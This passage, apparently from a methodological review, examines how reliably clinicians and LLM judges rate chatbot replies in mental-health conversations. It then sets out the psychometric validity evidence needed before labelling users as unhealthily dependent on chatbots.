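| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

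Every ICC is well below 0.40, the level below which the paper classes reliability as poor. The alpha for boundaries is −0.203, which is worse than chance, because the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5. Two scores for the same reply always came from different psychiatrists, so on average they differed more than two scores drawn at random from the pool, which sometimes came from the same psychiatrist. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings of the replies had a little in common and were not in opposite orders.

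The ICCs may also have been lower because the replies differed little in quality. Most mean scores were around 4, and a typical score was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. The same psychiatrists might have had higher ICCs on a sample with more bad replies.

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed modestly more about replies on some of the most dangerous topics than about replies on ADHD. The average deviation was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was about 0.14 points, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Jafari and colleagues stress that suicide and self-harm caused the most disagreement, although the average deviation was marginally higher for hallucinations.

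The psychiatrists also hardly distinguished between the severity of a potential harm and its likelihood. The two scores had a correlation of 0.914, which the paper takes as a sign that experts rely on an overall sense of risk. The rubric probably contributed, because it assigns a 5 on both scales to a reply with no harmful content. Many harmless replies would therefore produce a high correlation even if the psychiatrists judged severity and likelihood separately.

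### Three views of a good reply

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided active harm even if they offered little else. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat and not try again. C emphasised culture and circumstances, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

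These priorities led to different standards for boundaries. C gave high scores only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, because the chatbot could not know how isolated a user was or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. In 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4 for boundaries, C gave a 2.

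Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, not through error. The case is strong for boundaries, because psychiatrist C stated a rule and the scores fit it. The wider claim about three clinical philosophies is weaker. The researchers chose the psychiatrists to be diverse and had only one for each outlook, so they could not separate an outlook from that person's habits in using a five-point scale. The psychiatrists also explained their scores after rating, and people can find coherent reasons for scores they gave on instinct.

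The paper argues that C's scores are coherent because C gave the lowest scores for quality and the highest for harm, and it describes higher harm scores as meaning more harm. In the rubric, however, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C rated the replies as less empathic but safer than the other two did, which may be evidence against the coherence the paper claims. This reading is more plausible, since otherwise all three psychiatrists would have rated typical chatbot replies as gravely dangerous.

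The psychiatrists rated isolated replies, so applying their results to whole conversations is an inference. B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving a reply and may imagine different people. A long conversation would tell them more about the user, which could help them agree. But they would also have more to weigh, and judging dependence involves views about solitude and friendship that may not matter when rating a single reply about ADHD. Psychiatrists do not always agree even when they can examine a patient. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

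### Eleven psychiatrists instead of three

The pooled ICC across all eight factors was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist's ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, which matches the figure in the paper. Reaching 0.80 would take about eleven psychiatrists. The pooled figure overstates reliability, because it appears to count differences between factors, such as generally higher scores for harm than for boundaries, as real differences between the rated items. By the same calculation, reaching 0.80 would take 18 psychiatrists for severity of harm alone and 42 for boundaries alone.

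Jafari and colleagues think that averaging would be the wrong remedy even if someone paid for it, because the mean may express a view that no clinician holds. On the boundaries scale, for example, if A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still mildly over-directive. But A thought the reply had suitable boundaries and C thought it lacked the necessary disclaimer, so a reward model trained on such averages would learn a compromise that matches neither judgment.

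A larger panel would make the average more stable without removing this problem. Suppose eight of eleven psychiatrists share A's standard and rate a reply 4, while three share C's and rate it 2. The mean is 3.5, but it would be 2.5 if the proportions were reversed. Spearman-Brown treats the psychiatrists as a random sample from one pool, so it describes how precisely a panel estimates that pool's average opinion. It cannot be used to decide which mix of opinions the pool should contain.

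For some purposes, averaging is less of a problem than the paper suggests. All three psychiatrists rated every reply, so if C is uniformly harsher than A, the ranking of replies by mean score stays the same. The harshness would matter if the replies were divided among the psychiatrists, since a reply could then score badly only because C rated it, or if a fixed score decided whether a reply was acceptable. The paper does not report a consistency ICC, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from differences in harshness.

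### What a clearer rubric can settle

The paper argues that more calibration would not have helped, because the psychiatrists understood the instructions and differed in their values. Its boundaries scale gives reason to doubt this. A 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 means it states the chatbot's role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. The scale has no level for replies that lack a disclaimer but recommend professional care and do not overstep, and there are probably many of these. A psychiatrist would score such a reply 2 if they focused on the missing disclaimer and 4 if they focused on the recommendation.

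Separate yes/no questions would avoid this. Raters could record whether the reply included a statement that it came from an AI, whether it made a diagnosis and whether it recommended professional help. A and C would probably agree on nearly all of these answers. They would still disagree about whether a missing disclaimer makes a reply inadequate, but that disagreement would appear in a single question instead of spread over 360 scores.

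*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports much better agreement with a form of this kind. Six clinicians (two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists) rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide. Three clinicians read each conversation in full and filled in a form with 30 specific criteria. Together, the criteria determined a rating on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

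The result shows that clinicians can agree about whole conversations. The criteria include omissions, such as a chatbot's failure to encourage the user to seek support from someone they trust. Raters could check Ruth's conversation for a similar omission, because the chatbot never suggested that she call her friend. But the clinicians were mostly looking for particular things that a chatbot did or failed to do, and did not have to judge whether a relationship had become unhealthy or whether the framing had drifted.

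Part of the improvement also comes from judgments already built into the rubric. Under the rubric, failing to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI counts as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A and C could both apply this rule even if A thought it too strict and C too lenient. The clinicians' high agreement therefore shows that they could follow the rubric, but the people who wrote it chose the standard. The writers consulted outside clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, which made their choice better informed, but the standard still depends on their judgment.

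The study has other advantages over the psychiatrists' panel, so comparing them directly is unfair. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and they received feedback after every 30 conversations, although alpha was already 0.81 after the first 30. The 0.77 also pools five dimensions that clinicians rated very differently. Over half of their ratings for confirming risk indicated a high potential for harm, compared with under 2% of those for detecting it. Pooling the dimensions raises alpha in the same way as combining Moore and colleagues' random and flagged messages.

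In 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Such large differences can easily arise because the most serious criterion a clinician ticks determines the rating. Two clinicians who agree about almost everything in a conversation may give ratings at opposite ends of the scale because one thinks the chatbot did not do enough to address the user's reluctance to call a crisis line.

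### Agreement among other clinicians

Doctors given only a written guide agreed about as poorly as the three psychiatrists. In Nour's *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, 27 British and American doctors rated single exchanges from simulated mental health conversations. They scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was, using an instruction sheet that listed safe and unsafe behaviours and gave two examples. For the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated, ICC(2,1) was 0.31.

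Differences in harshness explain only part of the disagreement. After the researchers subtracted each doctor's average rating, the correlation between two doctors' ratings was still only 0.41. The doctors were therefore concerned about different replies, perhaps because they saw one exchange from the middle of a conversation without the earlier messages. Few may have been specialists, since most who disclosed a field were general practitioners.

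A psychiatrist also scored whole conversations from the same project, and the scores agreed well with an LLM judge's (ICC(3,1) = 0.73). Because only one psychiatrist rated them, this result does not show whether a second would have agreed, or whether whole conversations are easier to rate than single exchanges.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot responses in difficult conversations about severe mental health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance. They judged whether each response was desirable or undesirable, and their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. The 507 responses on emotional reliance are the closest match to the harms considered here, but OpenAI does not give a separate agreement figure for them.

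Because these percentages do not correct for chance, they are compatible with very different kappas:

| Share judged undesirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The calculation assumes that the clinicians used each label equally often. OpenAI reports how much the share of undesirable responses fell between models, but not the share itself, so readers cannot tell which row is closer. The clinicians judged the chatbot's responses, not whether the user relied on it too much.

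### Experts, crowd workers and LLM judges

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares experts with lay people on the same material, unlike these other studies. Three communication experts, a group of crowd workers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The 21 rating questions, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, came from four existing or new frameworks.

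Among the experts, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across the questions, with a median of 0.55. The paper reports that the experts agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, which fits the idea that training helps. It also states that the experts agreed more than the language models did, but the models' median alpha was 0.60, slightly above the experts'. The models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (median weighted kappas of 0.60 and 0.58, respectively).

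The question mattered at least as much as who answered it. Expert agreement was highest when the answer was visible in the text:

| What the experts rated | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |

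Even the experts' answers overlapped heavily on eight of the nine questions in one framework, where separate questions covered whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted and so on. The psychiatrists similarly gave nearly identical scores for severity and likelihood of harm. Splitting a judgement into finer parts is useful only if raters can distinguish them.

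One of the four sets had longer conversations, with a median of 13 turns. The experts' mean kappa on it was 0.55, compared with 0.46 on a set of two-turn conversations. Length alone evidently doesn't prevent agreement, although the two sets also used different questions. But the experts rated how supportively a person wrote over the whole conversation, not whether that support changed or became harmful.

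### Averages that hide disagreement over single replies

A larger study reported some very high agreement figures, but they apply to chatbots' average scores. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) built the MentalAlign-70k dataset from 1,000 one-turn conversations about mental health, each with one human response and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the responses on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings per judge.

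The ICC between the experts' and an LLM judge's ratings of how much guidance a response offered ranged from 0.85 to 0.95. The researchers averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC, so it measures whether the judges ranked nine models in a similar order. Even if a single rating had a reliability of only 0.02 as a measure of a model's general quality, the mean of 1,000 such ratings with independent errors would have a reliability of 0.95. Such an ICC, like the chatbot rankings in the simulation studies, is of little help in judging one response.

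For safety, the ICCs were much lower, from 0.26 to 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety may require expertise that language models lack. Another explanation is that the models barely differed in safety. The experts' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, whereas those for guidance ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. On individual responses, the squared error between the LLM judges' scores and the experts' was lower for safety than for any other attribute. The low ICCs show that the judges could not reliably rank nine similarly safe models, which is different from failing to recognise an unsafe response.

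The LLM judges' average empathy scores were also 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts'. None of these ICCs compares one expert with another, so they don't show whether the experts shared a standard.

### Many lay raters per conversation

Three raters are enough to reveal disagreement but too few to show how common each view is. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many safety ratings for each chatbot conversation. They recorded the raters' age, gender, and race or ethnicity, and kept the full distribution of votes within each group instead of reducing it to one label. Jafari and colleagues cite the dataset as evidence that raters' demographics systematically predict disagreement about safety.

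An invented example shows why the distribution of ratings matters. A hundred people read a conversation and 30 call it unsafe, so the majority label is "safe". If 15 of the 50 younger raters and 15 of the 50 older ones flagged it, age doesn't explain the disagreement, and the case may just be unclear. If 28 younger raters and 2 older ones flagged it, the two groups apparently interpret it differently. A panel of three younger raters would then flag the conversation by majority about 59% of the time, compared with less than 1% for three older raters. Each panel could have high agreement, but neither panel's ratings would show that the age groups differ.

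A difference between groups does not show what caused it. Younger raters might recognise slang that older raters miss, in which case the older raters' labels would be mistaken, or they might care more about a particular harm. The DICES ratings also cover different harms from those discussed here. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the five DICES categories as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy. People of different ages and cultures may well disagree about how much a person should confide in a chatbot, but to find out, somebody would have to collect similar ratings for dependence.

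### Telling error from principled disagreement

A disagreement is principled if both raters have read the conversation correctly and know the same facts but apply different standards. The simplest first check is to have each rater relabel some conversations a few weeks later. If raters disagree with their own earlier labels nearly as often as they disagree with each other, they are mostly making random errors.

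Jafari and colleagues report no repeated ratings, so their figures cannot separate random error from stable differences between the psychiatrists. In their pooled data, about 27% of the variance reflects real differences between the rated items. If the psychiatrists' repeated scores had a reliability of 0.90, random error would account for 10% of the variance and stable differences between the psychiatrists for 63%. If the reliability were 0.50, the shares would be 50% and 23%. Averaging would mostly blend competing standards in the first case, as the paper concludes, but would mostly cancel noise in the second. Their evidence on boundaries favours stable differences, but for a factor such as correctness either result is possible.

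Stable disagreement can still come from a mistake, since a rater may misread the codebook the same way every time. Researchers can test for this by asking raters to mark the words that led them to each label and then showing them the other raters' evidence. A rater who overlooked the sentence in which the chatbot suggested calling a friend will usually change the label, but one who saw it and thinks it was not enough will not. Raters should revise their labels privately, because in a group discussion a junior clinician may defer to a senior one without being persuaded.

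Disagreement caused by missing information, such as whether Ruth sees friends at work, can also look like a conflict of values. Researchers could write two versions of her case, one in which she does and one in which she doesn't, and check whether the raters then agree on each. If they do, "cannot tell" would have been the best label for the original transcript.

To show that a disagreement comes from raters' outlooks, researchers should record those outlooks before the rating begins and test whether they predict the labels. They also need several raters with each outlook, because a single rater's labels could reflect something else about that person. If psychiatrists who insist on disclaimers agree with one another much more than with colleagues who don't, the outlook is probably responsible.

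Some disagreements that sound like matters of principle also depend on facts. B fears that a cold reply drives people away, and a trial could test this. If most users kept writing after a cold reply, B might reasonably become more lenient. But a trial could not settle how much solitude is good for someone who prefers it.

When raters still disagree on principle, researchers can keep the separate votes, which they can use directly to train a detector, or choose one standard and say who chose it. They can also report how common a harm is under each standard. If 4% of conversations show dependence by a strict standard and 1% by a lenient one, publishing both figures is more useful than publishing the average, 2.5%, which is not the rate under either standard.

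## What psychometrics requires of a label such as unhealthy dependence

Even if a team's raters consistently apply one standard for unhealthy dependence, the team still has to show that the users it labels dependent really are. There is no blood test for dependence, and users themselves may not know whether they are dependent. Psychologists have long had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, describes the evidence such a label needs.

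### A network of expected relations

An employer who tests job applicants with wooden blocks can compare their scores with how well they later do the job. Job performance is the criterion, so the employer doesn't need to know what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with cases where no criterion is good enough. An expert's opinion isn't automatically an adequate criterion. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That behavior may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test score the rating is supposed to check. A psychiatrist who reads Ruth's chats and calls her dependent has also seen only some of the signs.

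Without a criterion, researchers have to state how the construct relates to other things and then test those relations. Cronbach and Meehl call these relations a nomological network. For unhealthy dependence, researchers might predict that dependent users find it hard to cut down, and that an outage upsets them more than it upsets other frequent users. They should also state what dependence is unrelated to, such as spelling ability.

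Their main example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, it correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which matters as much to the argument as the positive correlations because it makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

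A network is useful only if other researchers accept it. Cronbach and Meehl describe two people who disagree about whether aggressiveness includes repressed hostility. The same evidence convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Teams with different rules for exclusivity would have the same problem. A codebook for dependence should therefore list the expected relations, so readers can reject the theory before they look at the data.

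Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a measure is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose a team defines dependence as independent of warmth, but its labels correlate at 0.40 with a count of affectionate words. At least 16% of the reliable variance in the labels (0.40 squared) is then irrelevant to dependence. If the labels also correlate at 0.30 with a good questionnaire on dependence, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 9%. The relevant share is then between 9% and 84%, and more studies would narrow the range. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed the advice to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

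### Reading a multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ways. Two raters who apply the same codebook to the same transcript use similar methods, so their agreement is evidence of reliability. Agreement between a transcript label and users' questionnaire answers is better evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske call this convergent evidence.

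Psychometrics also requires discriminant evidence, which is evidence that a measure doesn't correlate too highly with measures of something else. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, peers' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children seem to have rated each other on a general impression.

Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulate every correlation so that they can see both kinds of evidence together. The numbers below are invented for an example in which a team has collected chats and questionnaires from 100 users. Reliabilities are in brackets.

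| | Dependence, transcript | Loneliness, transcript | Dependence, questionnaire | Loneliness, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence, transcript | (0.80) | | | |
| Loneliness, transcript | 0.65 | (0.78) | | |
| Dependence, questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.28 | (0.85) | |
| Loneliness, questionnaire | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.90) |

The two measures of dependence correlate at 0.30, which is above zero but modest. This correlation should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, but it isn't clearly higher than either of them (0.32 and 0.28). The transcript label for dependence therefore correlates with loneliness about as strongly as with dependence. The 0.30 should also exceed the correlation between the two labels that raters gave to the same transcripts, which is 0.65. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing this comparison was typical of research on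 individual differences. They also look for the same pattern of correlations among traits under every method, but that test needs at least three traits.

Chance could explain the small gaps but probably not the large one. With 100 users, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. Random error in the measures doesn't explain the large gap either. Correcting for it, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, raises 0.30 only to 0.36 but raises 0.65 to 0.82. If a team had reported only its reliability of 0.80, its label would have seemed good.

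Cronbach and Meehl warn that a failed prediction doesn't show whether one measure, the other or the theory is at fault. Here, the raters may have formed an impression of an unhappy user and marked both labels. A similar overlap appeared in the psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm, which correlated at 0.914. The team could test this explanation by assigning each label to different raters. If the correlation between the labels then fell from 0.65 to around 0.40, the figure for the two questionnaires, the shared impression was probably responsible. If it stayed at 0.65, the next thing to check would be the codebook, which might list "I have no one to talk to" as a sign of both traits.

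The questionnaire could be at fault instead, because dependent users may deny their dependence. Reports from a friend or partner would provide a third method. If these matched the transcript labels but not the questionnaire, the labels would seem more valid than the table suggests. If dependence on a chatbot is just one form of loneliness, the two questionnaires should correlate much more strongly than 0.40.

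### Validity as an argument about a score

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. He rejects the division in older testing manuals between content, criterion and construct validity, which led many practitioners to assume that one study of the appropriate type was enough. His definition of a score covers any summary of consistent behaviour, including a conversation label. A label may be valid as a record of what a user wrote but not as a diagnosis.

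Messick identifies two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure leaves out an important part of the construct, as when a codebook has no code for the invitations that Ruth declined. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something unrelated to the construct affects the score, such as the retired teacher's affectionate sign-offs. A codebook can have both problems, and fixing one may worsen the other. For example, adding a code for warmth might identify more dependent users but would also flag more people who are merely friendly.

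Messick divides construct validity into six aspects, but the five sources of evidence that researchers usually cite come from the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint statement by the American measurement professions. The sources are test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. *Macro- and Micro-Validation* (Newton, 2016) traces their history and Messick's influence on it. Newton objects that the list leaves out much that matters, including whether people carry out each step of an assessment as its designers intended. For conversation labels, this would include whether raters read the whole transcript.

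Kane's argument-based approach helps to decide which evidence to collect. Researchers write down every inference that leads from the observed behaviour to a conclusion or decision, along with its assumptions, and then ask whether the chain is complete and each inference plausible. For a service that warns dependent users, the chain might look like this:

| Inference | Assumption | How it could fail |
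|---|---|---|
| From messages to codes | Raters understand what the user meant | A joke receives the code for exclusivity |
| From codes to a score | The codes are combined sensibly | Frequent warmth outweighs rare compulsion |
| From one month to the user's usual behaviour | The month was typical | The user had the flu |
| From the chat to the user's life | The signs in the chat reflect reliance outside it | The user never mentions friends at work |
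| From a high score to a warning | Warnings help people with high scores | The user feels judged and hides the problem |

High agreement between raters supports only part of the first inference, since raters can all misread a joke in the same way. The table also helps a team decide how to spend its money. If nobody knows whether warnings help, another round of rater training is probably not worth funding.

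Theorists disagree about whether the last inference belongs to validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, considers the meaning of a score and the justification for using it to be incompatible concerns that people have confused by calling both "validity". Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, also want validity to cover only measurement. Shepard (2016) defends the broader view because people design tests for particular purposes and should validate them for those purposes. For dependence labels, it is practical to report evidence about meaning separately from the justification for use, since the same evidence about meaning can serve a prevalence study, a detector and a reward model. But how accurate a label has to be still depends on its use.

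### Whether dependence has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it correlates with other attributes.

*The end of construct validity* supports the objection with the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials gave off. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measures of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory. The paper argues that this is absurd because there was never any phlogiston to measure. Unhealthy dependence could have a similar problem. If the term only names a mixture of habit, loneliness and openness, then a label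 could not measure unhealthy dependence, no matter how many correlations seemed to support it.

The causal definition also rules out measures that work by coincidence. Suppose a detector flags people who write to a chatbot after midnight, and among office workers this correlates well with dependence. The detector responds to the hour, so it would also flag a nurse on night shifts who asks about bus times. This fault would show up in a correlational study of nurses but not in one of office workers.

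The two sides may partly be defining different things. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts Borsboom's view of validity as a property of instruments with Messick's view of it as a property of inferences. An instrument could respond to dependence before anyone had good evidence that it did, just as thermometers worked before physicists could explain heat. But researchers who must decide now whether to trust a label have only the evidence, and Borsboom's causal definition includes no standard for how much is enough.

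Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, questions the idea that a causal link could make an instrument valid unconditionally, because the link may hold in some circumstances and not in others. Dependence may cause a talkative user to write "you're the only one I can talk to" while an equally dependent but reserved user writes nothing similar, so the label would respond to dependence only in the talkative user. Even on a causal view, researchers have to say for whom and under what conditions the label works.

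Others accept part of the criticism. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends dropping nomological networks and separating the evaluation of theories from the validation of tests. That separation would be difficult for a new construct such as dependence on a chatbot, because there is no established theory to hold fixed while testing the label. Borsboom's objection is probably most useful as a reason to run experiments. If researchers change the signs of dependence in a conversation and the label doesn't change, the label cannot be responding to those signs.

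### A validation plan for unhealthy dependence

Suppose a team wants to label users as unhealthily dependent from a month of their chats. To gather evidence from content, the team would ask clinicians, frequent users of companion apps and people who have tried to quit them to review the codebook. Each reviewer would list the signs of dependence before seeing the codebook, and the team would compare the lists with its codes. If several people who had tried to quit mentioned cancelling plans and no code covered it, the codebook would be too narrow. The reviewers should also check the sample of conversations, because a codebook tested only on conversations from companion apps may miss someone who cannot choose a meal without asking a general-purpose assistant.

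The term "response processes" originally referred to what goes on in the mind of someone taking a test. A conversation label depends on at least two minds, the user's and the rater's. The team could ask 20 raters to think aloud as they read and to mark the words that decided each label. It could then edit 50 harmless conversations by adding an affectionate sign-off, and another 50 by adding a message in which the user admits to trying and failing to stop. Raters who apply the label correctly should change it for the second group but not the first. The team could also interview some of the users to check whether they meant what the raters thought they meant.

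An LLM judge needs a similar test, using changes to its instructions that don't alter their meaning. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which language models reversed many of their moral preferences when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabeled "(A)" and "(B)". A judge whose dependence labels changed with the punctuation of its rubric would be unsuitable, even if it agreed well with humans on one version of that rubric.

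For evidence from internal structure, the team would code about 500 users and examine which signs occur together. They would then need to compare the result with a theory of how the signs should be related. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency can lower validity. For instance, ten codes that all detect affectionate language would correlate strongly but still miss compulsion.

To test the label's relations to other variables, the team needs to study users who share their chats, answer questionnaires, keep a short diary and nominate a friend to answer questions about them. The team should publish its predictions beforehand, including the correlations it expects to be low. It could also compare people who have sought help for their chatbot use with equally frequent users who haven't. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a rough correspondence in comparisons like this. A label that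 separated the two groups perfectly would be suspicious, since some dependent people never seek help and some people seek help for other reasons. With consent, the team could also pause access for a few days and test whether the labels predict who finds the pause hardest.

A trial of the label in use would provide evidence about its consequences. The team might randomly choose half of the flagged users to receive a suggestion to contact a friend, then follow up on both halves, including users whom later interviews showed to be wrongly flagged. Messick argues that bad consequences count against validity only if they result from a fault in the measure. The label would therefore be at fault if the suggestion mostly reached warm, healthy users like the retired teacher, but not if it annoyed people who really are dependent, which would mean that the service had chosen a poor response.

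Messick also treats the values implied by a construct's name as part of validity. The name "unhealthy dependence" implies that the behavior is bad, whereas "frequent emotional use" does not, and a user might be treated differently under each name. The team should therefore ask reviewers with different views of solitude and technology whether the evidence supports the word "unhealthy".

Few validation programmes are this broad. Newton describes a survey of published validation studies across the social, behavioural and health sciences, which found that researchers had largely ignored response processes and consequences. These may be the most important sources of evidence for dependence labels, because raters can easily react to the wrong words and a false label can affect how a company treats someone.

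### One underlying state or a sum of parts

A team that has coded compulsive return, exclusivity and lost autonomy will usually want to combine them into a score. Whether it should add them depends on what the team thinks dependence is. One possibility is that dependence is a state of the person that produces all the signs:

sign *i* = weight *i* × dependence + error *i*

If dependence causes the signs used to measure it, psychometricians call the model reflective. The signs should then correlate across users, but be roughly unrelated among users with the same level of dependence. Adding them into one score makes sense because their errors partly cancel. The team can also drop one of several good signs without changing what the score measures.

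The alternative, a formative model, treats the signs as the parts that make up dependence:

dependence = Σ weight *i* × sign *i*

Socioeconomic status often works like this, because losing a job lowers a person's status, but a fall in status doesn't reduce the education they already have. The parts don't have to correlate, so low internal consistency isn't an objection to the measure. But leaving out a part changes the construct, and weighting the parts requires judgements that can't be derived statistically, such as how many cancelled dinners are as serious as one major decision handed over to a chatbot.

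An invented pair of users shows why the choice matters:

| | Compulsion | Exclusivity | Lost autonomy | Sum | Highest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If one state causes all three signs and each is an equally good indicator, the two users' sums are equally strong evidence of dependence. But the definition of emotional overreliance requires reliance to be compulsive, exclusive *or* autonomy-reducing, so Ana's severe compulsion is enough, while Ben's mild signs may not be. Using the highest of the three scores follows this definition more closely than adding them, because a lack of exclusivity then can't offset severe compulsion. Messick calls the match between a scoring rule and the structure of the construct "structural fidelity".

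Adding up code counts would be worse. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the total would mostly reflect the two most common reliance codes, neither of which they consider harmful in itself. The total would also rise with transcript length, because someone who writes 1,000 messages has more chances to receive every code. Unrelated codes could therefore correlate across transcripts and appear to reflect a single underlying state.

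Experiments can help choose between the models. If switching off notifications reduces compulsive return but leaves exclusivity unchanged, at least some of the signs have separate causes. The signs may also cause one another. When Ruth talks to the chatbot instead of her friends, her friends may stop inviting her, which gives her more reason to talk to the chatbot. Then the signs would correlate even if no common state caused them.

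Even a good reflective model may not describe what happens to one person over time. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that models of differences between people do not support causal claims about an individual. Dependence might explain why Ruth shows more signs than the retired teacher without explaining why Ruth showed more in the fourth week than in the first. To explain that change, researchers need repeated measurements of the same users and a model of how each one changes.

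### The same label in different groups

A label should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of how researchers apply psychological tests to language models, describe measurement invariance as measuring a construct in the same way across groups. For a yes/no label, people with the same level of dependence should have the same probability of being flagged, whatever group they belong to:

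P(flag | dependence, group) = P(flag | dependence)

Suppose that 5% of adults and 5% of teenagers are dependent, and that raters correctly flag 80% of the dependent users in both groups. They also wrongly flag 2% of the other adults and 10% of the other teenagers, because teenagers more often write things like "I would literally die without you". The measured rates would be 5.9% for adults and 13.5% for teenagers, although the true rates are the same. The raters might still agree almost perfectly, since they all take the exaggeration literally.

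Culture can have the same effect. A rater who values independence may see lost autonomy when a user asks someone else before every important decision, but this may be ordinary courtesy in a family that decides things together. Raters can also miss dependence where people rarely express need openly, because a dependent user's messages then contain few of the phrases in the codebook.

To test for such differences, researchers can check whether a code appears more often in one group than in another among people with similar overall levels of dependence. Ye and colleagues call such a difference in a test item differential item functioning. Matching people by their total code score is risky if most of the codes share the same bias. Matching them by interviews or an independent questionnaire would be better, although the questionnaire also needs to work equally well in both groups. Researchers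 can also change only the stated age in a conversation and see whether raters label it differently.

Comparing averages between groups requires strong evidence, as Lin (2026) explains for humans and language models in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. The same principle applies to groups of users. The same signs must belong together in both groups, each sign must be related to the construct equally strongly, and the thresholds must match, so that a given level of dependence leads to the same code. In the example with teenagers, the threshold for "cannot live without the chatbot" was too low for them.

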